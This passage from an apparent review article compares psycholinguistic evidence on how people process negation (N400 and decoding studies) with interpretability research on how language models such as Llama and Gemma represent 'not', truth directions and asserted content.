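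Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, addressed another weakness of the early studies, which had compared closely related words with words from a different category. Their sentences said that George Clooney is, or is not, an actor or a singer. Both professions are in show business, so calling him a singer is not absurd. In affirmative sentences, the false profession produced a larger N400. In negated sentences, the difference went the other way, as in Fischler's study, but it was not statistically significant. Haase and colleagues conclude that readers combined the negation with the profession immediately, but only partly.

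None of these denials serves much purpose, so Nieuwland and Kuperberg could still be right. The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* is harder to reconcile with their view. People had to guess the meanings of invented words, and a sentence like "A crilge is not a fish" could correct a wrong guess. The negation was very useful here, but the N400 still did not depend on it.

A denial can have a point and still be hard to predict, and predictability may be what matters. *Disentangling inhibition and prediction in negation processing* (2024) explains why this happens so often. Only a few continuations of "The Nile is in" are true, but "The Nile is not in" could truthfully end with Asia, Berlin or many other places. Even a reader who has fully understood the "not" has little basis for expecting any particular one.

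If so, the N400 should behave as it does in affirmative sentences when the negated word is predictable. According to Rück and colleagues, Nieuwland found this in 2016 when he controlled how often people supplied a given word when asked to complete the sentence. The usual difference between affirmative and negated sentences appeared only for words that people rarely supplied. Farshchi and Paradis (2025), in *Predictability effects in the processing of negation*, likewise found that the N400 after a negation was smallest for strongly expected words, larger for weakly expected ones, and largest for inappropriate ones.

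The best evidence comes from *To predict or not to predict* (Spychalska, Haase and Werning, 2025). In five ERP experiments, people compared sentences with pictures, and the number of ways each sentence could continue varied with the context. When the context pointed to one word, false sentences produced a larger N400 than true ones. When it left several possibilities open, true sentences produced the larger N400. Both patterns appeared with and without negation, so Fischler's reversal is not specific to negated sentences and can happen in affirmative ones too. The sizes of these effects did differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

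Predictability also explains two experiments with opposites that seem to contradict each other. In *When no doesn't mean no*, Schlesewsky, Jano and colleagues had 40 people read "The opposite of black is", followed by "white", "yellow" or "nice". The expected word "white" produces a P3, a positive brain response to something a person is looking out for. The researchers detected no change in this P3 when "white" followed "The opposite of black is not", although "not" should at least have ruled out "white" as the expected word.

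In *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts* (Farshchi, 2026), the context describes a patient in a deep sleep after surgery and continues with "the patient was not awake" or "the patient was not asleep". The false ending, "asleep", produced a larger N400, even though the context was about sleep. These are preliminary results from 15 people. Unlike in the black and white sentences, the story and the "not" together make one word predictable. "The opposite of black is not" doesn't make any particular true ending predictable, so no other word competes with "white".

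People verify negated sentences differently from affirmative ones even when the negated sentences are predictable. Rück and colleagues showed people pairs of shapes, such as a blue circle and a red square, and sentences like "The circle is not red". Circles have no lasting association with any colour, but in the simplest displays about 84% of people asked to complete a true negation gave the word the researchers intended. In the main experiment, people verified true affirmative sentences faster than false ones, but they verified true negations no faster than false ones, even in the predictable displays. Checking a negated sentence may well take the extra steps that Clark and Chase proposed, even if reading it doesn't.

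### What the N400 measures

*How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2020) summarises research indicating that the N400 is large by default and that a supportive context makes it smaller. A larger N400 therefore doesn't mean that the reader has noticed something wrong. In Fischler's experiment, "sparrow" may simply have made "bird" easier to process and done nothing for "vehicle". If so, the readers need not have compared anything with the supposition that a sparrow is a vehicle.

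Michaelov and Bergen test how much of the N400 can be explained by the statistics of text, using language models to measure how unexpected a word is. The measure is called surprisal:

S = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Researchers ran sentences from eleven ERP experiments through two recurrent networks, an older type of language model. In most cases, conditions that differed in N400 also differed in surprisal.

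One exception involved words that work a little like "not", such as "few" and "rarely". Readers find "defendants" easier than "sheriffs" after "Most prosecutors accuse", and their N400 is smaller. The advantage of "defendants" shrinks after "Few prosecutors accuse". The networks' surprisal difference did not shrink when "few" replaced "most", or when "rarely" replaced "often". In this case, people's early responses were more sensitive to these words than the models were.

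Newer models match the N400 more closely. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) used recordings of 334 people from nine laboratories to test whether the N400 is better predicted by the surprisal of eight models or by how often people gave the same word when asked to complete the sentence. GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT predicted the size of the N400 better than the human completions did, even though the models had seen only text. This may be because people completing a sentence have time to think and to use whatever they know about the world, whereas the N400 is over within about half a second.

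The N400 is therefore better evidence that readers have processed a negation than that they haven't. If adding "not" changes which word gets the smaller response, as it did in the scuba-diving sentences, the reader must have used the "not" by then. If adding "not" makes no such difference, the reader may not have processed the negation yet, or may have processed it at once but been unable to predict the next word from it. Rück and colleagues warn that this literature is circular, because some researchers assume that people process negation immediately and ask whether the N400 reflects it, while others assume that the N400 would reflect it and ask whether people process negation immediately.

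### Later responses, decoding and mouse movements

Differences that depend on the truth of a negated sentence tend to appear after the N400. Haase and colleagues describe a study by Wiswede and colleagues in which people who had to judge sentences showed an extra negative response to false ones. This response occurred 500–800 milliseconds after the last word of affirmative sentences and 800–1,000 milliseconds after the last word of negated ones. People who did not have to judge the sentences did not show it.

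In *Dogs Cannot Bark*, Herbert and Kübler (2011) played spoken sentences to 18 people, with a 1.5-second pause after the negation. Brain responses to true and false endings differed 600–1,000 milliseconds after the last word. For full sentences, they already differed between 300 and 600 milliseconds, but for word pairs such as "no summer – sun" and "no summer – winter", they differed only in the later period.

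An average like an ERP can hide patterns that are spread over many electrodes. Researchers can look for these patterns by training a classifier on the signals from all electrodes together, much as one trains a probe on a model's vectors. He, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate pattern analysis of EEG reveals nuanced impact of negation*, used this method with sentences like "A robin is not a bird" and "The woman reads no book". They also trained classifiers on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones, or the reverse. In the period of the N400, the signals for the two polarities were similar enough that classifiers trained on one worked on the other. Later, around 600 milliseconds, negated sentences showed a distinct pattern, but only for sentences like the robin example, which are true or false as a matter of general knowledge. He, Sommer and colleagues conclude that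 negation is processed in two phases that influence each other, and perhaps differently for different constructions.

Souza Filho, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *What is the role of pragmatic support in negation processing?*, used the same technique to test whether a good context removes the first step. Their 48 participants watched a robot that was learning shapes and colours and saw a supervisor comment on its work, for example "The square is not red on the screen". A negation had a point when it corrected a mistake the robot had made. A classifier could tell negated from affirmative sentences between 320 and 750 milliseconds after the colour word when there was no mistake to correct, but not when there was one. However, a classifier trained on one of these conditions and tested on the other could tell them apart between 316 and 564 milliseconds.

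Souza Filho and colleagues take this as evidence for the two-step account, because people seem to process negation in the same way with and without a supportive context. The result shows that some response to polarity carries over between contexts, but not that people represent the denied content first. The classifier detected whether the sentence contained a "not", and a reader who combined "not" with "red" immediately could produce the same signal in both contexts. Oddly, the transfer worked even though a classifier trained and tested on the supportive context alone found nothing. This could be because the signal is weak and easier to learn from the other condition.

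The clearest evidence that people represent the denied content before negating it comes from hand movements. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tracked the cursor as 78 people read phrases such as "really good" and "not good" one word at a time and used a computer mouse to place each phrase on a scale, for example from "bad" to "good". For affirmative phrases, the cursor moved towards the adjective's end of the scale from 300 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. For negated phrases such as "not good", it drifted towards that same end, "good", between 450 and 580 milliseconds, and moved towards the opposite end only from 700 milliseconds.

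The early drift was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the turn from one side to the other also appeared in a second group of 55 people who received no feedback on their interpretations. In that group, the path looked different for "not not". The phrases had no context, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a denial is expected. A person who understands "not" at once could also start moving, out of habit, towards the word they have just read.

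People also never placed "not good" as far along the scale as "bad", which makes sense because something that isn't good may be average. The same researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields from the brain, to test whether the brain treats "not good" as "bad". If it did, a classifier trained to tell the two adjectives apart would label "not good" as "bad" and "not bad" as "good", so it would identify the adjective less often than chance. Within 600 milliseconds of the adjective, accuracy for negated phrases was above chance, but lower than for affirmative ones. Negation appears to weaken the representation of "good" without turning it into that of "bad".

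Of the human results, this one comes closest to showing a separate representation of content. The adjective can still be decoded from the recordings when it follows "not", so the brain cannot be storing "not good" simply as "bad". But the decoding is less accurate under negation, and nobody has changed the content or the polarity in a human brain while leaving the other in place. The result also covers only the first 600 milliseconds. If readers later replace "not open" with "closed", as the experiments with doors suggest, the denied content may fade.

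### Representing a claim and accepting it

Briefly having "A sparrow is a vehicle" in mind is different from believing it. Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone argued in 1990, following Spinoza, that people accept every claim as they understand it and reject false ones only afterwards, with some effort. Their participants read invented facts about the meanings of foreign words and learned after each one whether it was true or false. When a second task interrupted them at that point, they later remembered more of the false statements as true, but did not remember more of the true ones as false. Uri Hasson and colleagues replied in 2005 that this depends on whether learning that a claim is false is informative. For example, learning that the claim "this person owns a television" is false tells us something about the person, and interruption did not have the same effect on claims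 like this. The reply is a convincing objection to the general rule, because one kind of claim that people can reject without first accepting it is enough to refute it. Neither side's results would follow from the two-step account, which is about what a reader represents and not whether they believe it along the way.

### What carries over to language models

The closest equivalent of the N400 in a language model is the probability it gives the next token. In Ettinger's tests, BERT's results on sentences about robins and trees look much like Fischler's N400s, and its better results on natural negations look like the N400s for the scuba-diving sentences. A small effect of "not" on these probabilities doesn't by itself show that a model cannot understand negation, because the same reasoning applied to N400s would lead us to conclude that people cannot understand it either.

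But the comparison doesn't excuse a model's wrong answers. A person whose N400 to "vehicle" is large after "A sparrow is not a" can still press the button for "true" a moment later, because people have a slower response as well as a quick one. A model that has to answer in one word has only its next-token probabilities for both. When it completes "A robin is not a" with "bird", it gives an answer a person would reject.

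Researchers who test models can learn more from the design of these experiments than from their results. A test made up of pointless denials partly measures how a model handles strange text. A better test would include denials of things that someone in the text believes, and would separately vary how predictable the last word is. Researchers in both fields already commonly train a classifier on one polarity or context and test it on another.

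The order of processing steps in people can't be applied directly to language models, because milliseconds of reading have no obvious counterpart in a transformer. Treating successive layers as successive moments is an assumption that needs evidence from the model itself. The order also doesn't show whether a reader represents the denied content separately from its negation. A reader might combine "not" with "open" immediately and still keep a record of each, or might first picture an open door and then replace it completely with a closed one. The second reader goes through both steps of the two-step account but keeps no separate record of what the sentence denied.

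## How a model computes negation, layer by layer

A transformer builds its vector for the last token of a statement one layer at a time, so researchers can check what the vector contains after each layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi checked whether it encodes the statement's truth, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model with 32 layers. At every layer, they trained a separate linear probe on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested it on negated ones.

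From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly all the false negations above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

### From the truth of the content to the truth of the sentence

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between true and false statements lies along each of the two truth directions from Bürger's equation. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.10. At layer 12, each accounts for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounts for more than t_P, whose share is falling. These figures fit the probe results, since a probe trained on affirmative statements carries over to negated ones only where t_G is longer than t_P.

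The early probes must be detecting whether the content is true, or perhaps only whether "Paris" and "France" are associated. The paper's conclusion that they "primarily capture sentence polarity" can't be right as stated. Every sentence they were trained on was affirmative, so they could not have learned polarity. A probe that detected only polarity would also give all negated sentences about the same score, so its AUROC on them would be near 0.5 instead of 0.

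On this reading, the vector at the end of "Paris is not in France" mostly reflects at layer 7 that Paris is in France, and at layer 16 that the sentence is false. Bürger's team studied layer 12, where both signals happen to be equally strong. Their two axes are real, but they describe a stage of processing rather than a permanent layout. This is good news for separate representation in the middle layers, where the truth of the content and the truth of the sentence are both available. It is less good for the later layers, where the first of these fades from the last token. (A direction with a small share of the variation can still be readable, so fading doesn't mean that the information has gone.)

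The stage comes at different depths in different models. Halfway through the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini looked for the direction along which paired true and false statements of both polarities differed most. This direction nearly coincided with t_P (cosine 0.959) and had little in common with t_G (0.157). The Llama model is already past this stage at the same relative depth.

Negation also seems to be one of the easier operations for a model to compute. When a statement required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five, truth became readable only in much later layers, and the AUROC reached only about 0.8. The AUROC began to drop with lists of three cities.

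### Asking the model for a verdict

These results are for statements that the model only reads. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the vector at the colon. For simple facts, the truth direction they found with these prompts was almost at right angles to the one for bare statements. In some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the new prompts. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions.

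Control experiments suggest that when someone asks a model whether a statement is true, much of the change in the direction representing truth occurs because the model is about to reply. When the researchers kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction was again close to the one for bare statements. When they replaced the question with the nonsense "Green table running bright." and kept "Answer:", the direction still shifted, though by less.

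The question did improve transfer from sums with two operations to facts about cities. Probes trained on the sums transferred only weakly without it but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it, and the nonsense opening brought no such gain. Even so, a probe for truth can transfer from affirmative to negated statements and then fail to do so when someone adds a few words to the prompt.

### Which components write the truth direction

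Vicidomini tested 14 models of up to about three billion parameters on pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and measured separately what attention and the MLPs add to the residual stream. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention's output separated true from false statements better than the MLP's output in every model. It also separated them better than the residual stream, which contains both outputs.

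After that layer, attention and the MLPs have opposite effects on how easily truth can be read. Switching off the MLPs in the next three layers made truth easier to read in all nine models tested, and in TinyLlama the AUROC rose from 0.574 to 0.785. Switching off attention instead made truth harder to read in eight of the nine. When Vicidomini removed just the part of an MLP's output that lay along the truth direction, the AUROC rose by only about 0.01 per layer, so the MLPs are not simply erasing truth. Removing the rest of the output made truth harder to read in later layers in three of six models, so those layers evidently use it.

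All these pairs were affirmative, and a direction fitted on affirmative statements mixes t_G with t_P. The MLPs might therefore be overwriting information about whether the sentence is true, or removing information about whether its content is true, as we would expect from the fading of t_P in Llama. Researchers need prompts that contain "not" to find the components that apply it.

### How "not" reaches the answer

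*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how models process "not" in prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt is paired with a version that replaces "not" with "indeed". The 648 pairs come from 162 questions, each worded four ways. Both versions in a pair have a correct answer, such as "dog" for "not" and "frog" for "indeed". The study uses base models with roughly seven billion parameters.

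A model could handle a phrase like "not an amphibian" in two ways. It could favour animals in general and make amphibians less likely, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could merge "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that favours words like "mammal", which they call construction. Suppression is more compatible with separate representation, because a model that uses construction to turn "not gas" into something like "solid" may no longer represent whether the text said "not gas" or "solid".

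In Llama-3.1-8B, attention first copies information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether the text contained "not" or "indeed". The classifier also worked on new prompts, although some of its accuracy may come from detecting "indeed". The vectors for the two versions differed in much the same direction whatever the negated word was. At this layer, the representation is therefore close to the form h = c + s·v, in which the model adds polarity (s·v) to content (c) without mixing them further.

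Attention carries the combination to the end of the prompt at around layer 14. To show this, Zhou and colleagues restricted the last token's attention to itself and the first token of the text, which holds nothing useful. When they did this in the layers around 14, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply. Replacing attention's output with its output from the "indeed" prompt also changed right answers into wrong ones. Neither experiment tests whether the model represents negation separately from what is negated, since both affect "not" and "amphibian" together.

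They then used the logit lens to examine attention's output. This technique applies the model's last step to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the words that the vector makes more or less likely. For "not" with "gas", attention's output raised "solid". It raised "inland" for places that are not near the ocean. For over 80% of the prompts, another language model, used as an annotator, judged that at least one of the ten most strongly raised words in some layer fitted the negated phrase. Words for the thing denied, such as "Europeans" when the prompt ruled out Europe, were among the most strongly lowered for over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and rely more on construction.

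The two percentages are not a fair comparison, because far more words fit "not in Europe" than fit "Europe", and the annotator saw up to ninety raised words per prompt across nine layers. Running the same annotation on the "indeed" prompts would show how many matches to expect by chance. The individual examples are better evidence, because a match as precise as "inland" is unlikely to occur by chance.

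In the last step, MLPs from about layer 17 to layer 25 turn the result into particular answers. Zhou and colleagues studied these MLPs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set, ideally each with a single meaning. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". However, they found such features for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected.

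### Late attention and wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues measured the models' performance in two ways. Accuracy is how often the right answer gets a higher score than the wrong one. Sensitivity is how often replacing "indeed" with "not" moves the scores in the right direction, by any amount. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by six points after "indeed" and by one point after "not", the model is sensitive to "not" because the lead has shrunk, but it is still inaccurate because "frog" is the wrong answer after "not".

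| Model | Accuracy with "indeed" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

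Sensitivity is a weak test because even the smallest shift counts. But scores above 95% rule out the idea that these models ignore "not", and make it unlikely that an accuracy of about 50% comes from guessing. Copies of OLMo-2 saved during training also provide evidence against guessing, which would have kept accuracy near 50%. Accuracy on negated prompts instead fell sharply early on and later recovered, although the model was already sensitive to negation by then.

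Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to attention in later layers. An attention layer consists of many heads, each of which copies from its own set of earlier positions. At around layer 17 in Llama, some heads at the last token promote "frog" whether or not the prompt contains "not". When the researchers switched off attention at the last token from a certain layer onwards, every model improved, and Mistral gained more than 20 points (last column of the table). Accuracy on the "indeed" prompts had nearly reached its usual level by that layer, so switching off the later attention reduced it only slightly.

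The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same prompts on which they report results. About a third of the answers also remain wrong, so the late heads can't fully explain the failures. Still, the experiment shows that in many of the failures the model had already combined "not" with the content and later layers overrode the result, which the wrong answers alone couldn't show.

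There is also some evidence of influential heads in a much smaller model, but it is hard to interpret. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and found a few heads in layers 4 to 6 that affect its response to negation. They compared the probability of the same word in both sentences and counted it as a failure when "not" made the word less likely. But a model should make a word less likely after "not" if the word is the true completion, so GPT-2's 100% failure rate on sentences about capitals looks more like a success. Switching the heads off made the word less likely after "not", and so did feeding them values from the affirmative sentence. No simple account of what the heads do fits both results. On an outside set of sentences, the average score barely changed, from 0.762 to 0.755.

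### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon and colleagues studied a different kind of prompt, in which the answer to avoid never appears. They took questions from six benchmarks about facts, fictional worlds and images, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to make about 105,000 pairs of original and negated questions. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. Gemma 3-27B repeated its original answer least often, for 37% of the negated questions, and Llama 3.1-8B most often, for 71%. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna for 52%. When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

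The researchers examined cases where Gemma 3-12B had changed its answer to see how it did so. As in Zhou's prompts, "not" acts indirectly, and the direct path from it to the last token contributes very little. Its effect first reaches the words that specify the kind of answer, here "the capital of", and is strongest there in layers 8 to 11. It then reaches the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25.

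At the last token, "not" changes the vector in almost the same way whatever the question. The change for a single question had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with the average change over all questions. Because the change is so similar for questions about capitals, occupations and shirt colours, it can't contain the replacement answer. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the vector, the model gave the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, compared with about 5% without the subtraction.

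This result bears on whether polarity can be changed independently of content. The researchers subtracted a signal that all the negated questions share, and the model then named Madrid, so the information about Spain was still available, though not necessarily in the same vector. The subtraction also undid many of the later changes in attention, which suggests that the model attended to the word "Spain" again and retrieved the answer from there. Content and polarity may be separate here partly because the model keeps them at different positions in the text.

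The effect was weaker in other models. Gemma 3-4B returned to its original answer in 40% of cases, up from 14%, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 12%, up from 1%. In Llama 3.1-8B, the subtraction had no effect at the layer the team first chose. When the team applied it at layer 14 and continued it while the model wrote its answer, the balance between the two answers moved 21% of the way back.

After the signal arrives, three things happen in Gemma 3-12B:

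- Some heads look less at "Spain". One head in layer 31 gave it 36% of its attention in the original questions and 9% in the negated ones.
- Other heads look more at "the capital of", which supports cities in general and no city in particular.
- Certain units in the MLPs, known as neurons, promote a favourite answer of the right kind, such as Paris.

A model's favourite answers stay much the same whatever answer it has to avoid, so it is more likely to mistakenly repeat its original answer when that answer is also its favourite. For example, a model whose favourite city is Paris is more likely to answer "Paris" to "What is not the capital of France?" This pattern held in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

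Other failures happen because the same changes are too small. When Gemma repeated its answer, the head in layer 31 still gave the equivalent of "Spain" 17% of its attention. Yoon and colleagues took 606 such failures and doubled the effect of negation on 256 neurons, after which the model repeated its answer in 58.6% of them. This comes close to testing whether models represent negation too weakly, and in a large minority of these failures they appear to. However, the score measures only whether the answer changed, and the new answer could still be a bad one.

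Results from a new training method support the same conclusion. The researchers measured how "not" shifted the model's scores for its next token, enlarged that shift until a different answer scored highest, and trained the model to match the enlarged shift. After training on one benchmark, Gemma changed its answer in 97% of cases on that benchmark, up from 58%, and in 85% of cases on the other five, up from 47%. Ordinary training on examples of acceptable answers raised the rates about as much, but the model learned to give the same few answers nearly every time.

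### An odd thing to ask

People don't normally ask what is not the capital of Spain. Someone who heard the question might assume the speaker had made a slip and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. Yoon and colleagues had a language model check their questions, but they told it to judge grammar, not naturalness. This is a concern because, in the studies of brain responses, people's early responses seemed to overlook the "not" when the denial was pointless.

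One of the six benchmarks partly avoids the problem by using incomplete sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". No one is asking a question, so a model has no questioner's slip to correct, and filling in "association football player" makes the sentence false. All eight models repeated themselves more often on these sentences than on the factual questions. The denials are still pointless, so a model may have little basis for predicting what a writer would say next.

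Zhou's prompts are a stronger reply because one like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" could easily come from a quiz or a school exercise, and models still got about half of these prompts wrong. The failure is probably real, but 37–71% probably overstates how often it would occur in ordinary use. Testing people on the same questions would show how large the overstatement is.

### Two accounts of the same computation

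Zhou's and Yoon's accounts are more alike than their summaries suggest. In both, "not" first affects the words next to it, attention in the middle layers passes the result to the end of the prompt, and MLPs then promote particular answers. In both, the model also weakens the answer it should avoid. They differ most on where the new answer comes from. Zhou's models seem to derive it from the meaning of the negated phrase, while Yoon's default to an answer they already favour.

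The prompts may explain this difference. "Amphibian" is in the text, so a model can combine it with "not" before it retrieves an answer. "Madrid" is not in the text, so the model can't combine it with "not" until it has retrieved it, and interfering with the retrieval is easier. But some of Zhou's examples could also be favourites. Attention promoted "America" when the prompt ruled out Asia, and America would be an equally good answer if the prompt ruled out Europe. A researcher would have to vary the excluded place and see whether the promoted words change with it to tell a constructed meaning from a favourite.

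They also explain failures differently. Zhou attributes them to late heads that promote the original answer, while Yoon attributes them to too weak a push away from it. Either problem would leave the original answer as the model's top answer, and a model could have both. Yoon and colleagues checked whether the paths that supply the original answer were stronger in the failures and found no sign of this in any of four models.

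Three of the findings can be lined up by depth, because Zhou's and Poulis's teams both used Llama-3.1-8B, one in its base version and the other as an assistant:

| Layer | Where | What the researchers found | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | at the negated word | "not" is almost perfectly readable | Zhou and colleagues |
| 7 | at the end of a statement | the truth of the content dominates | Poulis and colleagues |
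| 12 | at the end of a statement | the truth of the content and of the sentence are equally strong | Poulis and colleagues |
| about 14 | at the end of a prompt | attention brings in the negated phrase | Zhou and colleagues |
| 16 | at the end of a statement | the truth of the sentence dominates | Poulis and colleagues |
| about 17 | at the end of a prompt | attention promotes the answer that ignores "not" | Zhou and colleagues |

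The signal for the truth of the sentence becomes stronger than the signal for the truth of the content at about the depth where attention moves information about the negated phrase. The two findings may describe the same step, although they come from different prompts and the teams may number layers slightly differently. An easy test would be to switch off attention around layer 14 while the model reads "Paris is not in France" and see whether t_G still becomes the stronger signal.

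Both papers also compare models with people, and both get the human evidence partly wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite Zuanazzi's team in support of construction. But in that team's brain recordings, "not" only weakened the representation of "good", which looks at least as much like suppression as construction. The participants eventually arrived at a new meaning, but the recordings don't show them building it.

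Yoon and colleagues say in their introduction that people, unlike models, first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. They cite Fischler's team, whose results have a simpler explanation, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg, whose results count against a fixed order of steps. In their appendix, they more cautiously allow that the steps may overlap. The brain recordings also came from people who read or judged sentences and didn't have to name a city that isn't the capital of Spain. People given that task might well just think of Paris.

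### Single features that change polarity

Yoon and colleagues subtracted an average change, which removes everything that usually comes with "not", including any signal that a question is strange. Sparse autoencoders allow more precise edits because a researcher can add or remove one feature at a time.

In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues used invented words so that the model could not rely on its knowledge of the world. They found a small set of features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike, so these features are unlikely to be detectors for a single word. Changing the features reversed the model's logical state. GPT-2 Small did little better than chance on similar tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about its negation heads.

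*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tested whether features transfer across languages by choosing one feature per model using English and applying it to sentences in four languages. Adding or removing the feature flipped polarity at least 91% of the time in every language in Gemma-3-4B, and at least 93% of the time in Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma's feature, at layer 4, responds to the negating word itself. Llama-3.1-8B's feature, at layer 13, responds to the words in a negated context. Layer 13 is just before the depth at which Zhou and colleagues found that attention carries the negated phrase to the end of the prompt.

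For polarity, these features do well on all three tests, since they also largely separate negated sentences from affirmative ones. But a high flip rate doesn't by itself show that the content stays the same.

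## Whether models mark supposed, attributed and fictional content as not asserted

A model that represented content separately from whether it is asserted would represent the same content in "Paris is in France" and "Ann thinks that Paris is in France", and would also represent whether the writer asserts it. Researchers need tests other than truth probes to check for this, because a good truth probe should classify the clause as true in both sentences.

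Early work looked at what models conclude from such sentences. The CommitmentBank, which Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser published in 2019, contains 1,200 short passages from real texts. In the last sentence of each, a verb such as "think" or "know" introduces a clause, and the verb appears in a question, a negation, an if-clause or a sentence with a word like "might". People rated how certain the writer was that the clause was true. In the same year, Alexis Ross and Ellie Pavlick tested BERT on 137 verbs that take such clauses. BERT's conclusions depended on the verb and on negation, as they should. But people treated the clause as true more often than linguistic theory predicts, and BERT did so even more often than people did. We would expect this from a model that treats content as asserted by default and misses some exceptions.

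### Premises labelled correct or incorrect

Most truth probes are applied to single statements with nothing before them. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a probe's output for one statement depends on another statement before it. Some of their prompts are about a picture that the model can't see. One gives "Four children are playing in some water" as a correct description of the picture, followed by the hypothesis "The children are wet". Others use school science, such as facts about New York's winter followed by an answer to a question about its shortest days.

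The researchers changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the premise, replaced the premise with an unrelated one, scrambled its letters or left it out. They call the change that a premise labelled correct makes to the probe's probability for the hypothesis the premise effect,

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

where p(h) is the probability without a premise and p(h; q⁺) the probability after a premise labelled correct. They then measured several errors as multiples of PE. With q′ for an unrelated premise and q⁻ for one labelled incorrect, the main ones are:

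| Error | Size | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text matters | \|p(h; q′) − p(h)\| / \|PE\| | an unrelated premise changes nothing |
| A denied premise still counts | (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, or 0 if that is negative | the model takes the text at its word |
| The label matters | \|p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)\| / \|PE\| | the model ignores the label and uses its own view of the premise |

The last two errors can't both be zero. Suppose the probability is 0.5 without a premise and 0.9 after a correct one. If "incorrect" brings it back to 0.5, the second error is 0 and the third is 1. If it stays at 0.9, the second error is 1 and the third is 0.

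Here are the average probabilities that one kind of probe gave to hypotheses that follow from the premise, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model:

| Statements | No premise | Premise labelled correct | Premise labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Pictures | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The label "incorrect" removed about three quarters of the premise's effect for school science, but less than a quarter for pictures. The effect that remained for pictures is more likely to come from a link between "water" and "wet" that works whatever the label says than from denied descriptions being nearly right. A denied description may be nearly right, for instance if there are five children instead of four, but this hardly justifies 0.81. The model's own view can't explain the effect either, because the model has never seen the pictures.

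An unrelated or scrambled premise also often shifted the verdicts of probes trained on statements without premises, about as much as the real premise did. Training the probes on statements with premises reduced this error but didn't remove it. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the label had more effect after instruction tuning, which suggests that this tuning makes a model more likely to accept what a text says.

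Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. They took premises labelled correct and, in layers 8 to 14, moved the vectors at the end of each premise along the truth direction towards "false". The probability of hypotheses that the premise supports then fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and the probability of hypotheses that it contradicts rose. If the change had simply carried over into later vectors, both probabilities would have moved the same way. So the model seems to use the premise's position along this direction when it evaluates what follows, although the researchers measured the effect with the same probe direction, not with the model's answers.

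These experiments show that a truth direction imperfectly reflects truth given the context. They don't isolate force, because a writer who calls a description incorrect is still asserting something.

### Decoding who does what

A truth probe classifies a statement as true or false but doesn't recover its content. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) decoded the content in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", they wanted to recover who has which job. Finding the four concepts (Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist) in the model's vectors isn't enough, because the same four appear if Greg and Laura swap jobs.

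Their method relies on an earlier finding that the vectors at such words are approximately sums of two parts:

vector at "Greg" = part for Greg + binding part for the first pair
vector at "nurse" = part for nurse + matching binding part for the first pair

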